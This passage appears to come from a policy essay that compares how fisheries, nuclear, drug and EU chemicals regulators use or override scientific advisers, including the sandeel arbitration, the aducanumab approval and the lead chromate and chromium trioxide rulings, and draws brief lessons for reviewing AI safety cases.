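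The best protection is a published method for estimating σ. In 2011 Stephen Ralston and colleagues compared repeated assessments of 17 Pacific stocks and estimated σ at about 0.36 from how much the assessments disagreed. This method misses any error that all the assessments share, so the true figure is probably higher. Underestimating σ has a modest effect at these probabilities. If the committee uses 0.5 when the true value is 1.0, a council that thought it had accepted a 40 per cent chance of overfishing has accepted about 45 per cent.

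The formula also needs an overfishing limit to start from. Where scientists can't estimate one, the committee may recommend a catch based on past catches that it considers sustainable. In that case nobody has calculated a probability, so the committee chooses the level of risk as well as assessing it.

A council with fishermen on it has an obvious reason to want a bigger catch. It can loosen its risk policy for future years, but the law still stops it from setting a catch limit above the one recommended. Pew credits the 2006 rule with putting US fish stocks on the path to recovery, although Pew campaigned for such limits and isn't neutral.

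### What ICES is asked, and what ministers do with the answer

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, provides most of the advice on catches in the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic. The European Commission uses that advice to propose limits, and national ministers meeting in the Council of the EU decide. The EU negotiates limits with Britain or Norway for the stocks it shares with them.

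ICES advises at the request of clients, including the Commission and the British and Norwegian governments, and their objectives shape what it recommends. If the clients have agreed a management plan and ICES considers it precautionary, the recommended catch follows that plan. Otherwise, for stocks with a full assessment, ICES aims for maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. For stocks with poorer data, it gives more cautious advice. Governments adopted MSY as a goal by treaty and statute, and someone who cared more about seabirds than about the supply of fish to eat would choose a goal that left more fish in the sea.

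Some of these choices are hard to spot once they are built into a calculation. EU plans let ministers choose from a range of fishing rates around the rate that gives MSY, and a text from the Council of the EU says that the ranges "are set out in the relevant ICES advice". ICES calculated them to a specification that fishing anywhere in the range should reduce long-term yield by no more than 5 per cent. A different tolerance would have produced different ranges.

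The same plans contain another 5 per cent rule, which is closer to a risk tolerance. Ministers must set limits so that a stock has less than a 5 per cent chance of falling below Blim, the level at which it may no longer reproduce properly. According to conservation groups in FishSec's *Joint NGO Answer Public Consultation Fishing Opportunities for 2026* (2025), ICES frequently recommends a maximum catch that carries a higher risk. ClientEarth's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities briefing 1* blames decision-makers as well, for the way they frame their requests for advice.

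If the groups are right, ministers could follow the scientists' headline figure and still break the law. Coalition Clean Baltic's *Fisheries Ministers Risk Breaking EU Law, Jeopardising Baltic Sea Recovery* accuses them of exceeding the 5 per cent limit when they set the quota for central Baltic herring 15 per cent above its 2025 level. Asking an adviser for a single number makes this more likely when the law has more than one objective. A table showing the risk of each possible catch is safer, and ICES publishes such tables alongside its headline advice.

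### How often do ministers exceed the advice?

The latest figures look contradictory:

- For 2026, the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities 2026* (2025) reports that ministers set 81 per cent of limits in the Atlantic, Skagerrak and Kattegat in line with MSY advice. The announcement concerns stocks that the EU manages alone.
- Of 79 limits that Britain negotiated for the same year, only 31 (39 per cent) were in line with scientific advice and 46 (58 per cent) exceeded it. Cefas, which made the assessment, could not score the other two. These figures come from Speare-Cole, in *UK has ‘ignored science on fish stocks collapse’ in 10 years*.

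The difference depends a lot on which stocks each body counted. A government that manages a stock alone loses catch when it cuts the limit but also gets the benefit, whereas some of the benefit from cutting the limit on a shared stock goes to its neighbours. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024) found the same pattern among stocks with full assessments: 94 per cent of limits for EU-only stocks followed the advice, against 73 per cent for those shared with Britain. Ministers also exceeded precautionary advice, which is based on weaker data, more often than MSY advice.

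Scoring the limits also takes some judgement. A catch limit may cover an area that doesn't match the range of a biological stock, which makes the comparison "potentially open to interpretation", according to the UK Government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*.

The share of EU-only and EU–UK catch limits that exceeded scientific advice fell from 71 per cent in 2016 to about a quarter in 2024, according to FishSec's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities briefing 2* (2025). But Newswav's *Campaigners warn UK is fishing our future away* reports that the number of British limits in line with advice fell from 35 in 2025 to 31 in 2026.

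Non-binding advice can fail badly, as it has for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The countries that fish it could not agree on how to share the catch, so each set its own quota. Over 15 years, these quotas together exceeded the recommended catch by an average of 39 per cent, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. Five countries could overshoot by that much if each claimed 28 per cent of the recommended catch, and each could tell its voters that it had asked for a reasonable share. ICES recommended a 77 per cent cut for 2026.

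Other departures from scientific advice are easier to defend. Boats fishing for haddock also catch cod, so if the cod limit is zero, the haddock fishery may have to close even if the haddock stock is healthy. The EU and Britain therefore set small limits for such by-catches, at levels meant to let the stocks rebuild, according to Press Club Brussels' *Council approves EU-UK fishing deal for 2026*. Speare-Cole reports in *Conservationists call for end to overfishing as experts issue zero-catch advice* that ICES has advised catching no cod in the Irish Sea, the western Channel or the southern Celtic Sea in 2027. That advice is based on what the cod need, so ministers still have to decide how many haddock boats to keep in port to protect them.

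Decision-makers are sometimes more cautious than their scientists. For 2027, EU ministers raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 per cent but kept it below the recommended level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*. The Commission has proposed cutting the catch of sole in the Bay of Biscay by 15 per cent, although fishing at maximum sustainable yield (MSY) would require a cut of only 9 per cent. Scientists had warned that even the MSY catch might not let the stock recover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. Ministers were due to decide on 14 and 15 December 2026.

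Stocks have improved under this system, but more slowly than EU law required. The share of assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic and nearby seas that were overfished fell from 67.5 per cent in 2003 to 31 per cent in 2024, according to Commission data in a Council of the EU document. The law had required sustainable fishing rates for all stocks by 2020. Critics also point out that a stock can remain small long after fishing has eased. According to an analysis in *Science* that FishSec quotes, only 28 per cent of 50 stocks in the greater North Sea met the EU's legal objectives in 2022.

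A binding ceiling like the American one would probably have protected mackerel better, if the countries had been able to agree to it. But it would also have forced ministers to follow zero-catch advice that didn't account for the haddock boats. When advice is non-binding, anyone can still check the decision against the published number. ClientEarth and Cefas could count departures from ICES's advice only because ICES gave it in tonnes. If a reviewer of an AI safety case writes forty pages of reservations without a clear conclusion, outsiders can't check the regulator's decision in the same way.

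### Canada: one department for science and management

Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans employs the scientists who assess fish stocks. It also manages the fisheries and advises the minister, who has wide discretion over who may fish and how much. Critics of this arrangement usually begin with the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, which the department overestimated through much of the 1980s. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

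Jeffrey Hutchings, Carl Walters and Richard Haedrich made the best-known case against the department in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (1997). Using cod and Pacific salmon as examples, they accused the department of interfering with scientific conclusions, suppressing uncertainty and threatening to discipline scientists who discussed peer-reviewed results in public. They wanted a serious debate about moving the science to a politically independent organisation. Three of the department's staff, Doubleday, Atkinson and Baird, published a rebuttal in the same journal that year.

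The department was responsible for protecting wild salmon and also for promoting the salmon farms that might be infecting them. In 2012 a public inquiry led by the judge Bruce Cohen recommended removing the promotion of salmon farming from the department's mandate.

An independent body might not have saved the cod. It would have had the same misleading data, including catch rates that stayed high because trawlers kept finding the remaining dense shoals. It would mainly have handled disagreement better. Inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling, had commissioned biologists who questioned the official assessment as early as 1986. A body with no fishery to run would have had less reason to defend its earlier numbers, and the minister might have learned sooner that the experts disagreed.

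### The sandeel case: what does "based on" science mean?

Even when ministers need not follow scientific advice exactly, a court may have to decide how far they can depart from it. An international tribunal did so in a dispute over sandeels, small fish that many seabirds feed to their chicks. In March 2024 Britain closed the English and Scottish waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing. The closure mostly hurt Danish boats, and the EU challenged it under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed its relations with Britain since Brexit. The treaty lets each side manage its own waters but requires it to base its measures on the "best available scientific advice".

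The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2024-45 Ruling* (2025) interprets the phrase "best available scientific advice". Advice is scientific if it is objective, transparent, founded on evidence and rigorous by the standards of its discipline. ICES has a special place in the treaty, but national bodies can also give such advice. Whether advice is the "best available" depends on how it compares with other advice, including any the government could reasonably have obtained at the time, so a government can't avoid inconvenient science by not asking for it. A challenger can win by producing better advice or by showing that the existing advice is so flawed that it could not be the best available, so it doesn't have to build a rival model.

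The EU tried to show such flaws in a prediction by three British public bodies. They had used a model of the North Sea ecosystem to predict that closing UK waters to sandeel fishing would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7 per cent in about ten years. They assumed that 58 per cent of the sandeel catch came from UK waters, but their figures left out Norwegian boats. The EU put the share at 39 per cent. At roughly that share, the predicted gain falls to 4 per cent.

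The arbitrators agreed that 7 per cent was probably too high and that the British scientists might have used a more rigorous method. They still accepted the advice because the EU had not shown that the error was serious enough to disqualify it, and the model was only part of the evidence. A review of the scientific literature, which the EU didn't challenge, supported a similar conclusion, and officials had told ministers that the forecast was uncertain.

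### Why the science could not settle it

The EU and Britain both accepted that "based on" does not mean "conform to". A measure needs a rational or objective connection with the advice, but a government may also weigh other relevant factors. Scientific advice is only one of several principles that the treaty requires governments to consider, and another is that measures should be proportionate. ICES had also said that it advises on whole stocks and cannot judge what birds need at individual feeding grounds, so national governments would have to deal with that.

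Seabirds and fishing income were also difficult to weigh against each other because they have no common unit. The arbitrators mentioned "the interplay of value judgments" about how much weight each factor deserves, and declined to do the weighing themselves. They asked only whether the decision-makers had considered the important factors and used them to reach a decision.

Scotland passed this test. Its officials had estimated the cost to EU boats at £3.1 million to £4 million a year and compared a full closure with partial, seasonal and voluntary ones. They knew the treaty guaranteed the EU stable access to British waters until 30 June 2026. They also had a reason not to wait, since bird flu had killed many seabirds in 2022.

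The English decision failed because ministers hadn't finished their part of the work, although the advice was good enough and the objective was legitimate. They had considered an estimated loss of £41.2 million a year in revenue for EU boats. But the arbitrators found no sign that they had properly weighed the EU's right of access during the guaranteed period, or analysed why the closure couldn't wait until that period ended. After the public consultation, ministers also hadn't considered whether closing only part of the area would be enough.

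The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* calls the failure a procedural error and says that Britain had no obligation to reopen English waters, while the Commission's account, published by EU Reporter (2025), stresses that Britain breached its duty to give EU boats full access. On 19 May 2025 the government reconsidered and kept English waters closed. The same day, it agreed a new period of mutual access with the EU from July 2026 to June 2038, so officials had to ask whether that agreement changed anything, as the UK Government's *Sandeel advice June 2025* (2025) records.

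The fish stayed off limits after the ruling, but the government now had to explain why protecting seabirds justified overriding a right it had granted by treaty. A reference to "the science" can hide that sort of judgement.

Verfassungsblog's *The “Best Available Science”* (2025) makes a stronger criticism. It agrees that the arbitrators refused to derive the decision mechanically from the science, but argues that they then protected the British model from real scrutiny. They dismissed one objection for lack of evidence, another because the flaw wasn't material, and others because better data weren't reasonably obtainable. These dismissals resulted partly from requiring the challenger to prove its case, so the arbitrators' acceptance of the model is weak evidence of its accuracy. A scientific reviewer should apply a stricter standard than the arbitrators did.

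The same article describes a South African case in which the minister asked an international panel of scientists how to draw no-fishing zones around penguin colonies so as to balance the benefit to the birds against the cost to the fleet. In August 2023 she announced ten-year closures, apparently without using or explaining the panel's analysis of that trade-off. Conservationists challenged the decision in court as irrational, but the parties settled in 2025, so no judge ruled on whether it was. The minister was entitled to strike a different balance from the panel's, but after asking for a method, she should have explained why she didn't use it.

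### Where fish stocks and AI systems differ

Fisheries scientists have long-running data that AI reviewers lack. The Commission's figures cover 60 stocks in EU waters of the north-east Atlantic for each year from 2003, and show each stock's fishing rate relative to the rate that would give MSY. Scientists can also check each forecast against the next survey, which is how Ralston and his colleagues could estimate σ. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and DeepMind expected its scheming argument to cover successors for only about four months. Reviewers will rarely assess the same system often enough to learn how far off their assessments tend to be.

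Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is hard to estimate, but it is a measure in tonnes that governments have agreed on. AI regulators have no accepted equivalent. A fishery council can specify "a 40 per cent chance of overfishing" and its scientists know what to calculate, but reviewers given "a 40 per cent chance of severe harm" would have to ask what counts as severe and over what period.

Nobody would accept a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and the American division of work becomes much less reliable at low probabilities. If a council would accept only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes, z is about −4.75. The formula then gives a catch limit of about 930 tonnes with σ at 0.5 and about 86 tonnes with σ at 1.0. Doubling σ therefore reduces the catch by more than 90 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when the accepted probability was 0.40.

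The result also depends on the bell curve being accurate several standard deviations from the middle, where there are almost no data to check it. The council would still have chosen the risk, but the committee's guess about the extremes would largely have determined the catch. To protect its authority when the risk is a rare disaster, an AI regulator therefore has to decide both the acceptable probability and what scientists should assume where they lack evidence.

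Fisheries managers can also usually correct a limit that was too high by lowering it the next year, and most stocks recover. The collapse of northern cod shows that this doesn't always work. Some harms from AI, such as a service outage, might be reversible too, but a regulator can't undo a mass-casualty event by tightening the rules the next year.

The phrase "best available" would also cause trouble in AI regulation. Under the sandeel treaty, a lack of adequate scientific information is no excuse for delaying measures to protect fish. Relying on the best available advice is sensible there, because the stock would be unprotected while a government waited for perfect evidence. But a developer applying to release a model wants permission to create a risk. If it needed only the best available evidence, a survey of 16 employees might be enough if nobody had anything better. An AI regulator would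 also need a minimum standard of evidence, and the power to refuse an application when the best available evidence falls below it.

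## What happens when regulators of reactors, medicines and chemicals ignore or lean on their advisers?

A regulator can misuse good scientific advice by overruling it or by relying on it without enough scrutiny. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an Alzheimer's drug after its outside advisers had rejected the main evidence for it. EU judges annulled the European Commission's permission for two toxic pigments because the Commission had relied on its advisers' opinion without checking that it settled the legal question. US law requires an advisory committee to review every new nuclear plant, but it protects only part of the committee's work, and the White House has been cutting back the rest since May 2025.

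### The reactor permit of 1956

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked it for permission to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reported internally that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In August the commissioners approved construction anyway, by three votes to one.

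Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) write in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* that the dissenting commissioner told Congress about the committee's report. The agency offered to show the report to the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, but only if members kept it confidential, and they refused. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy and didn't get one.

In their defense, the commissioners had called the permit conditional, and the company had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. But refusing a reactor is much harder once someone has paid for it and built it.

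In 1957 Congress established the committee in law, required it to review every application for a commercial reactor, and made its reports public unless they contained classified information. The agency had objected that publication would make the advisers less candid. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change the substance of their findings just because others could read them.

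Part of the Michigan reactor's fuel melted in October 1966. This is only weak evidence that the committee had been right, because its 1956 complaint was about missing information, not a particular fault.

### From application to letter

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation in 1975 and inherited the committee. Applicants submit a safety analysis, which can run to a thousand pages, and the NRC's staff check it against the regulations. The committee reviews both the analysis and the staff's evaluation. Its members, at most 15, work part time and report directly to the commissioners, who appoint them. Most meetings are open, and each review ends with a public letter. The staff publish a reply to any recommendations, explaining what they will change or why they won't, and the commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

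At a public session in June 2026, the committee's leaders explained how their work differs from the staff's (transcript in NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). They start with what any reactor has to do (control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and keep radioactive material inside) and ask how the plant under review does it. They also look for anything new, such as an unfamiliar fuel or valve, and ask whether it can perform its function. They call this a review of the safety case, which they sometimes have to assemble themselves from scattered documents.

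Dave Petti, the committee's vice-chairman, said that one established vendor had compared its physics software with 100 or 200 benchmark cases, and every result was within two per cent. A developer of an advanced reactor could manage about three and a half cases, which someone checking for compliance would consider too few. Petti thought reviewers should ask how bad the consequences would be if the software were wrong, because a large safety margin can compensate for thin data. Reviewers of AI safety cases also have thin data, but they seldom have anything like a temperature limit from which to measure a margin.

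### Which reviews are compulsory?

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review applications to build or operate a power reactor. NRC's *§ 52.53 Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2007) extends this requirement to the certification of standard designs, and NRC's *§ 52.87 Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2007) extends it to combined licences to build and operate. Since 1962 the committee has reviewed amendments to a permit or licence only when the commissioners think it advisable.

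A regulator can waive its own rule more easily than a statute. Another NRC regulation requires the committee to review every application to extend a reactor's licence. According to WorkTraining's *NRC grants exemption from ACRS review for Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant*, the agency exempted the California plant from this review after its staff found no significant new concerns. The staff may well be right, but the committee exists to check their findings, so those findings are an odd reason to leave it out.

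### Do the letters change anything?

The committee has no veto. Its chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners that it was "not a gate that you have to go through". But its letters can lead to design changes. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee held 40 meetings on a small reactor from NuScale and wrote 27 reports. It concluded that the design was safe enough to build, but listed several unresolved risks, including that water containing too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, might reach the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design before it applied to raise the reactor's power, and the committee then recommended approval.

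The committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 per cent of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year in full, and the rest in part. But the committee was assessing its own work, and the percentage counts a correction to a guidance document the same as a change to a reactor.

Industry groups complain that the reviews are slow and repeat the staff's work. Bowen and colleagues found that past reviews took about 3 to 11 per cent of the time needed to license a new reactor. They estimated the average cost of a report at $183,000 to $245,000 by dividing the committee's budget by its output. This excludes the time applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings, which may cost as much again. Richard Meserve, one of the three authors, used to chair the NRC, so he may be inclined to favour its procedures.

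Many reviews find nothing to change. The committee recommended action on only one of the six early site permits that the NRC has issued since 2000, asking for a fuller account of the danger from explosions on Mississippi River traffic near the Grand Gulf site. This record supports letting the committee skip some reviews. But nobody could have known in advance that Grand Gulf would be the exception, so it matters who chooses which reviews to skip.

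Sometimes the NRC's staff disagree with the committee. At the June meeting Petti described a developer of a new type of reactor that wanted to depart from accepted design criteria, the basic safety requirements for a plant. The committee objected because the technology had no operating experience to justify the change. The staff didn't agree, though Petti thought they still had time to refuse. The developer had also marked all its criteria as commercially secret, so the committee couldn't discuss them in an open meeting. Halnon suspected that some companies were designing the plant first and then writing criteria to match. An AI developer could similarly look at its test results first and then set its own capability thresholds to fit them.

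### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It orders a cut in the staff and functions of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards "to the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations, and tells the committee to concentrate on new or noteworthy issues in licensing (Federal Register, 2025). In *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the NRC interprets the minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The commissioners can still refer other matters to the committee.

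The committee responded quickly. One member now screens each document and recommends whether the others need to read it. The committee has also cut its nine or ten subcommittees to three. Until recently, its review came late. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who has also worked in the industry, recalled that people thought of it as running a gauntlet. Now the committee starts when the NRC accepts an application and works alongside the staff, so it can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it.

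Most of this seems sensible, and some of it began before the order, but less of the discussion is now public. The committee has replaced some formal subcommittee meetings with telephone calls and informal "engagements". Its letter on a major rewrite of the reactor rules, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), acknowledges six months of closed sessions with the staff. Readers can see the committee's conclusions but not which objections it dropped.

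The same letter is good evidence that the committee still does useful work. The committee supported the new rules in general but warned that removing detailed requirements could create new dangers. Under the draft guidance, designers could generally disregard accidents whose initiating events happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The committee suggested that the NRC also consider consequences in each frequency category, since frequency alone doesn't measure risk. It also pointed out that the siting guidance didn't make clear whether designers of very small reactors had to consider a runaway reaction in which the emergency shutdown fails.

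Congress may go further than the president. The US House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a bill text dated 8 July, would have the committee review a licence application only if the commissioners asked, though the committee could propose a review. Bowen and colleagues would let the committee decide whether to review an application, as the NRC proposed in 1975. They argue that the commissioners have a narrower range of technical knowledge than the committee and would probably take advice from staff who may not want their work examined.

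Their other reason is political. In 2025 the president dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they worry that they could be dismissed too. A commissioner with that worry might find it safer not to ask for a review than to receive an awkward one. A statutory duty to consult protects the regulator as well as the public, because nobody can blame it for requesting a review that the law requires.

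### France puts its experts inside the regulator

France took a different course by merging its nuclear safety adviser and regulator into a single authority, the ASNR, on 1 January 2025. Before then, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which employed about 1,700 people, assessed the operators' safety arguments, and a much smaller regulator, the ASN, made the decisions. The IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could compare them with the ASN's decisions.

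The French government first tried to merge the nuclear regulator and its technical adviser through an amendment in early 2023, but the National Assembly voted it down. A parliamentary office for science and technology then backed the merger, and parliament passed a separate law in 2024. France was planning at least six large new reactors while extending the lives of old ones. Supporters thought a single body would avoid delays between the two institutions, make better use of scarce specialists and communicate more clearly in a crisis. They could also point out that most of the American regulator's experts already work in-house.

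Much of the institute's staff opposed the plan, as did many environmental groups. They feared that experts who worked for the same organisation as the decision-makers would start to shape their advice around the decision they expected, and that disagreements which used to appear in published opinions would be settled privately. They also thought it reckless to reorganise the safety bodies just as their workload was growing. Parliament tried to address the main objection by telling the new authority to separate assessment from decision-making in its internal rules and to publish the results of its assessments.

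Neither side has proved its case. Accidents are rare, so two years is too short to see an effect on them. A published assessment by the authority's own staff is still useful, but readers can't tell whether a manager asked for changes before it came out. The comparison with America also leaves out the ACRS, which checks the NRC's in-house experts. The new French authority still consults standing groups of outside specialists, and they matter more now that the separate institute has gone.

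### How an FDA advisory committee works

The FDA's own scientists review every application for a new drug, and the agency can choose to consult outsiders as well. If it does, it sends the application to a standing committee for that field, made up mostly of doctors and researchers, with a statistician and often a patient or consumer representative. FDA staff write the questions for the committee. Members read briefing documents from the company and the agency. At a public meeting, they hear presentations from both and comments from patients and other members of the public, and then usually vote, though the agency doesn't have to follow the result.

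*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), by C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues, covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions agreed with 88 per cent of the committees' votes.

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found more disagreement. Across 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, some of them on products other than drugs, the FDA disagreed with its committees about 22 per cent of the time.

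The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. In the earlier study, the FDA was usually stricter. In the later one, it approved drugs after a negative vote more often than it refused them after a positive vote, according to RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*.

Part of the explanation may be when the researchers stopped counting. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, a report by a professional society for regulatory staff, breaks down the 62 decisions in the earlier study in which the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Of these, 48 were refusals of new products, and 29 of those products later won approval. Counting eventual outcomes would therefore leave only 33 strict decisions. Companies often return with more data after a refusal, whereas approvals are seldom reversed.

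The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisory committees doesn't prove that they have much influence. The agency's scientists and the outside experts read the same trials and would often reach the same conclusion separately. The agency also chooses which drugs to send. If it sent only easy cases, it would agree with its advisers nearly every time and learn almost nothing from them. A better test of the committees' influence is how the FDA responds when one firmly gives it unwelcome advice.

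### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab to slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials with the same design because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined somewhat more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

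On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous-system drugs whether it was reasonable, given the other evidence, to treat the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voting members said no and one was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes this as ten votes against approval. That is much the same in practice, although the FDA had asked the committee about the evidence and not about approval.

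The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on a different ground. Its accelerated approval programme lets it approve a treatment for a serious disease based on the treatment's effect on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, and the agency decided that this was enough. But at the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency wasn't using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of effectiveness. The agency never asked its advisers whether reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

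Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember".

Within weeks of approving the drug, the FDA narrowed the label to patients with mild disease, and its acting head asked for an outside investigation of the agency's contacts with Biogen. Congressional investigators later found those contacts "atypical". Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to people in clinical trials. The drug failed commercially, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it.

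The FDA's decision was more defensible than its procedure. The agency was entitled to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate in a drug for a fatal disease with few treatments, because that is a value judgement. It was also plausible that clearing amyloid might help. Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, slowed decline modestly in a large trial, and an FDA committee unanimously accepted that evidence in 2023. But whether a fall in amyloid predicts a benefit is largely a scientific question, and the FDA's advisers on the earlier drug were well qualified to answer it.

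An AI regulator could easily do the same. Suppose reviewers reject a developer's argument that its model is incapable of serious harm, and the regulator approves the model because of its safeguards instead. The regulator may be right, but nobody has reviewed the argument it relied on. A regulator should send the new argument to the reviewers before deciding.

### Asking less often

The FDA rarely approves a drug over an advisory committee's objections. Daval put the number at about one a year between 2010 and 2021, in remarks reported by AJMC (2024). The bigger change is that the FDA has largely stopped consulting its committees about new drugs. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that committees reviewed 59 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021.

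Some of the decline may be reasonable. A committee adds little when a drug plainly works and its risks are familiar, and meetings take months to prepare. To prevent the FDA from abusing its freedom to skip committees, US law requires it either to refer a new drug to one before approval or to write a summary of its reasons for not doing so, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Judging by the figures, this duty seems easy to satisfy. An official can explain why the agency didn't seek advice far more easily than why it rejected advice it received.

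The retreat continued in 2025. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said in September that he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. He thought them redundant, partly because the agency had begun publishing its letters refusing approval. He left in November. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, held "expert panels" on subjects such as menopause hormones and antidepressants in pregnancy. The agency picked the speakers for each one, and the panels didn't vote. Critics complained that most of the speakers already agreed with one another. Such panels may produce good ideas, but they are a poor check on the agency that chooses the speakers.

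Refusal letters don't replace an advisory committee either. They explain to a company, and now to the public, why the FDA turned a drug down, so they wouldn't include a warning about an approval, such as the one the aducanumab committee gave.

### Two committees for one chemical

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, companies need permission to use certain very dangerous substances. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risks or that the social and economic benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. According to the European Ombudsman, two committees of independent experts at the European Chemicals Agency then give opinions. The Risk Assessment Committee considers the danger to health and the environment, and the Socio-Economic Assessment Committee considers the benefits and the alternatives. The Commission drafts a decision based on their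 advice and takes it to a committee of national governments.

This arrangement divides the work more neatly than most regulators do. It separates estimating harm from weighing costs and benefits, and leaves the decision to a political body. But each institution can easily assume that another has checked the hard part.

### Lead chromates

In 2016 the Commission allowed the company DCC Maastricht to sell two lead chromate pigments for several uses, including yellow road markings. Both are toxic, and Sweden had argued that safer alternatives were already in use. The Commission relied on the opinion of the socio-economic committee, which had accepted, with some uncertainty, that suitable alternatives were lacking.

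Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in case T-837/16. The court took particular notice of the Commission's condition that customers could use the pigments only where no other substance could give the performance they needed. The applicant was supposed to prove almost exactly that before it got permission. By turning the legal test into a condition, the Commission had left paint makers to answer a question that it should have answered itself.

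The Commission appealed and lost on the main point in February 2021, in case C-389/19 P. According to VATupdate's *ECJ Research and technological development C-389/19 P Commission vs Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission hadn't met its obligation to verify that alternatives were unavailable for the various uses. But the Court set aside the lower court's refusal to keep the authorisation in force while the Commission reconsidered. In *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, the environmental journalist Hunter (2021) treated the judgment as a rebuke to a permissive regulator.

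The committee's opinion wasn't enough to justify the Commission's decision, because the law makes the Commission responsible for deciding and puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If real doubt about the alternatives remains after everyone has presented their evidence, the applicant hasn't met the condition, even if an adviser thinks alternatives are probably lacking. The Commission has to read the opinion critically and check that the reasoning is complete and fits the legal test, but judges don't expect it to repeat the scientists' work.

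Calling a paint "suitable" also involves a value judgement. A paint company may reject a yellow paint that fades a year sooner, while a road authority that wants less lead beside its roads may accept it. Committee members can estimate how fast the paint fades, but the Commission has to decide how much fading is acceptable.

### Chromium trioxide

The Commission largely repeated this mistake in December 2020, when it authorised several uses of chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. Months earlier, the European Environmental Bureau's *Letter to REACH Committee* (2020) had warned that the application was very broad and that the applicants lacked evidence about the risk to workers and about alternatives for all the uses it covered. The bureau is a campaign group, but the Court of Justice later found much the same faults.

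The European Parliament brought case C-144/21 and won it on 20 April 2023, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reports. The judgment annulled the authorisation to use chromium trioxide in three broad kinds of plating and surface treatment, and part of the authorisation for making the mixtures they require, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025).

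The risk committee had done much of its job here by reporting significant uncertainty about workers' exposure, because the applicants had measurements from only a small share of the workplaces. The Commission tried to address this by requiring more measurements after approval and an earlier review. The Court held that such conditions can't make up for an application that doesn't meet the legal test. The Commission could have used them to manage a properly assessed risk, but nobody had done that assessment.

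The EU's one-year fishing exemptions work in a similar way, but the worst they are likely to do is kill some fish. If an AI regulator approved a model on condition that the developer study its dangerous abilities later, that would be much closer to the chromium case.

The Court let the plating continue by keeping the authorisation in effect for up to a year while the Commission decided again, as CIRS's *EU General Court annuals authorization for chromium trioxide* explains. Businesses had relied on the authorisation, and closing them overnight would also have done damage. But workers remained exposed to a carcinogen under an authorisation that should never have been granted.

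### When the advisers are wrong

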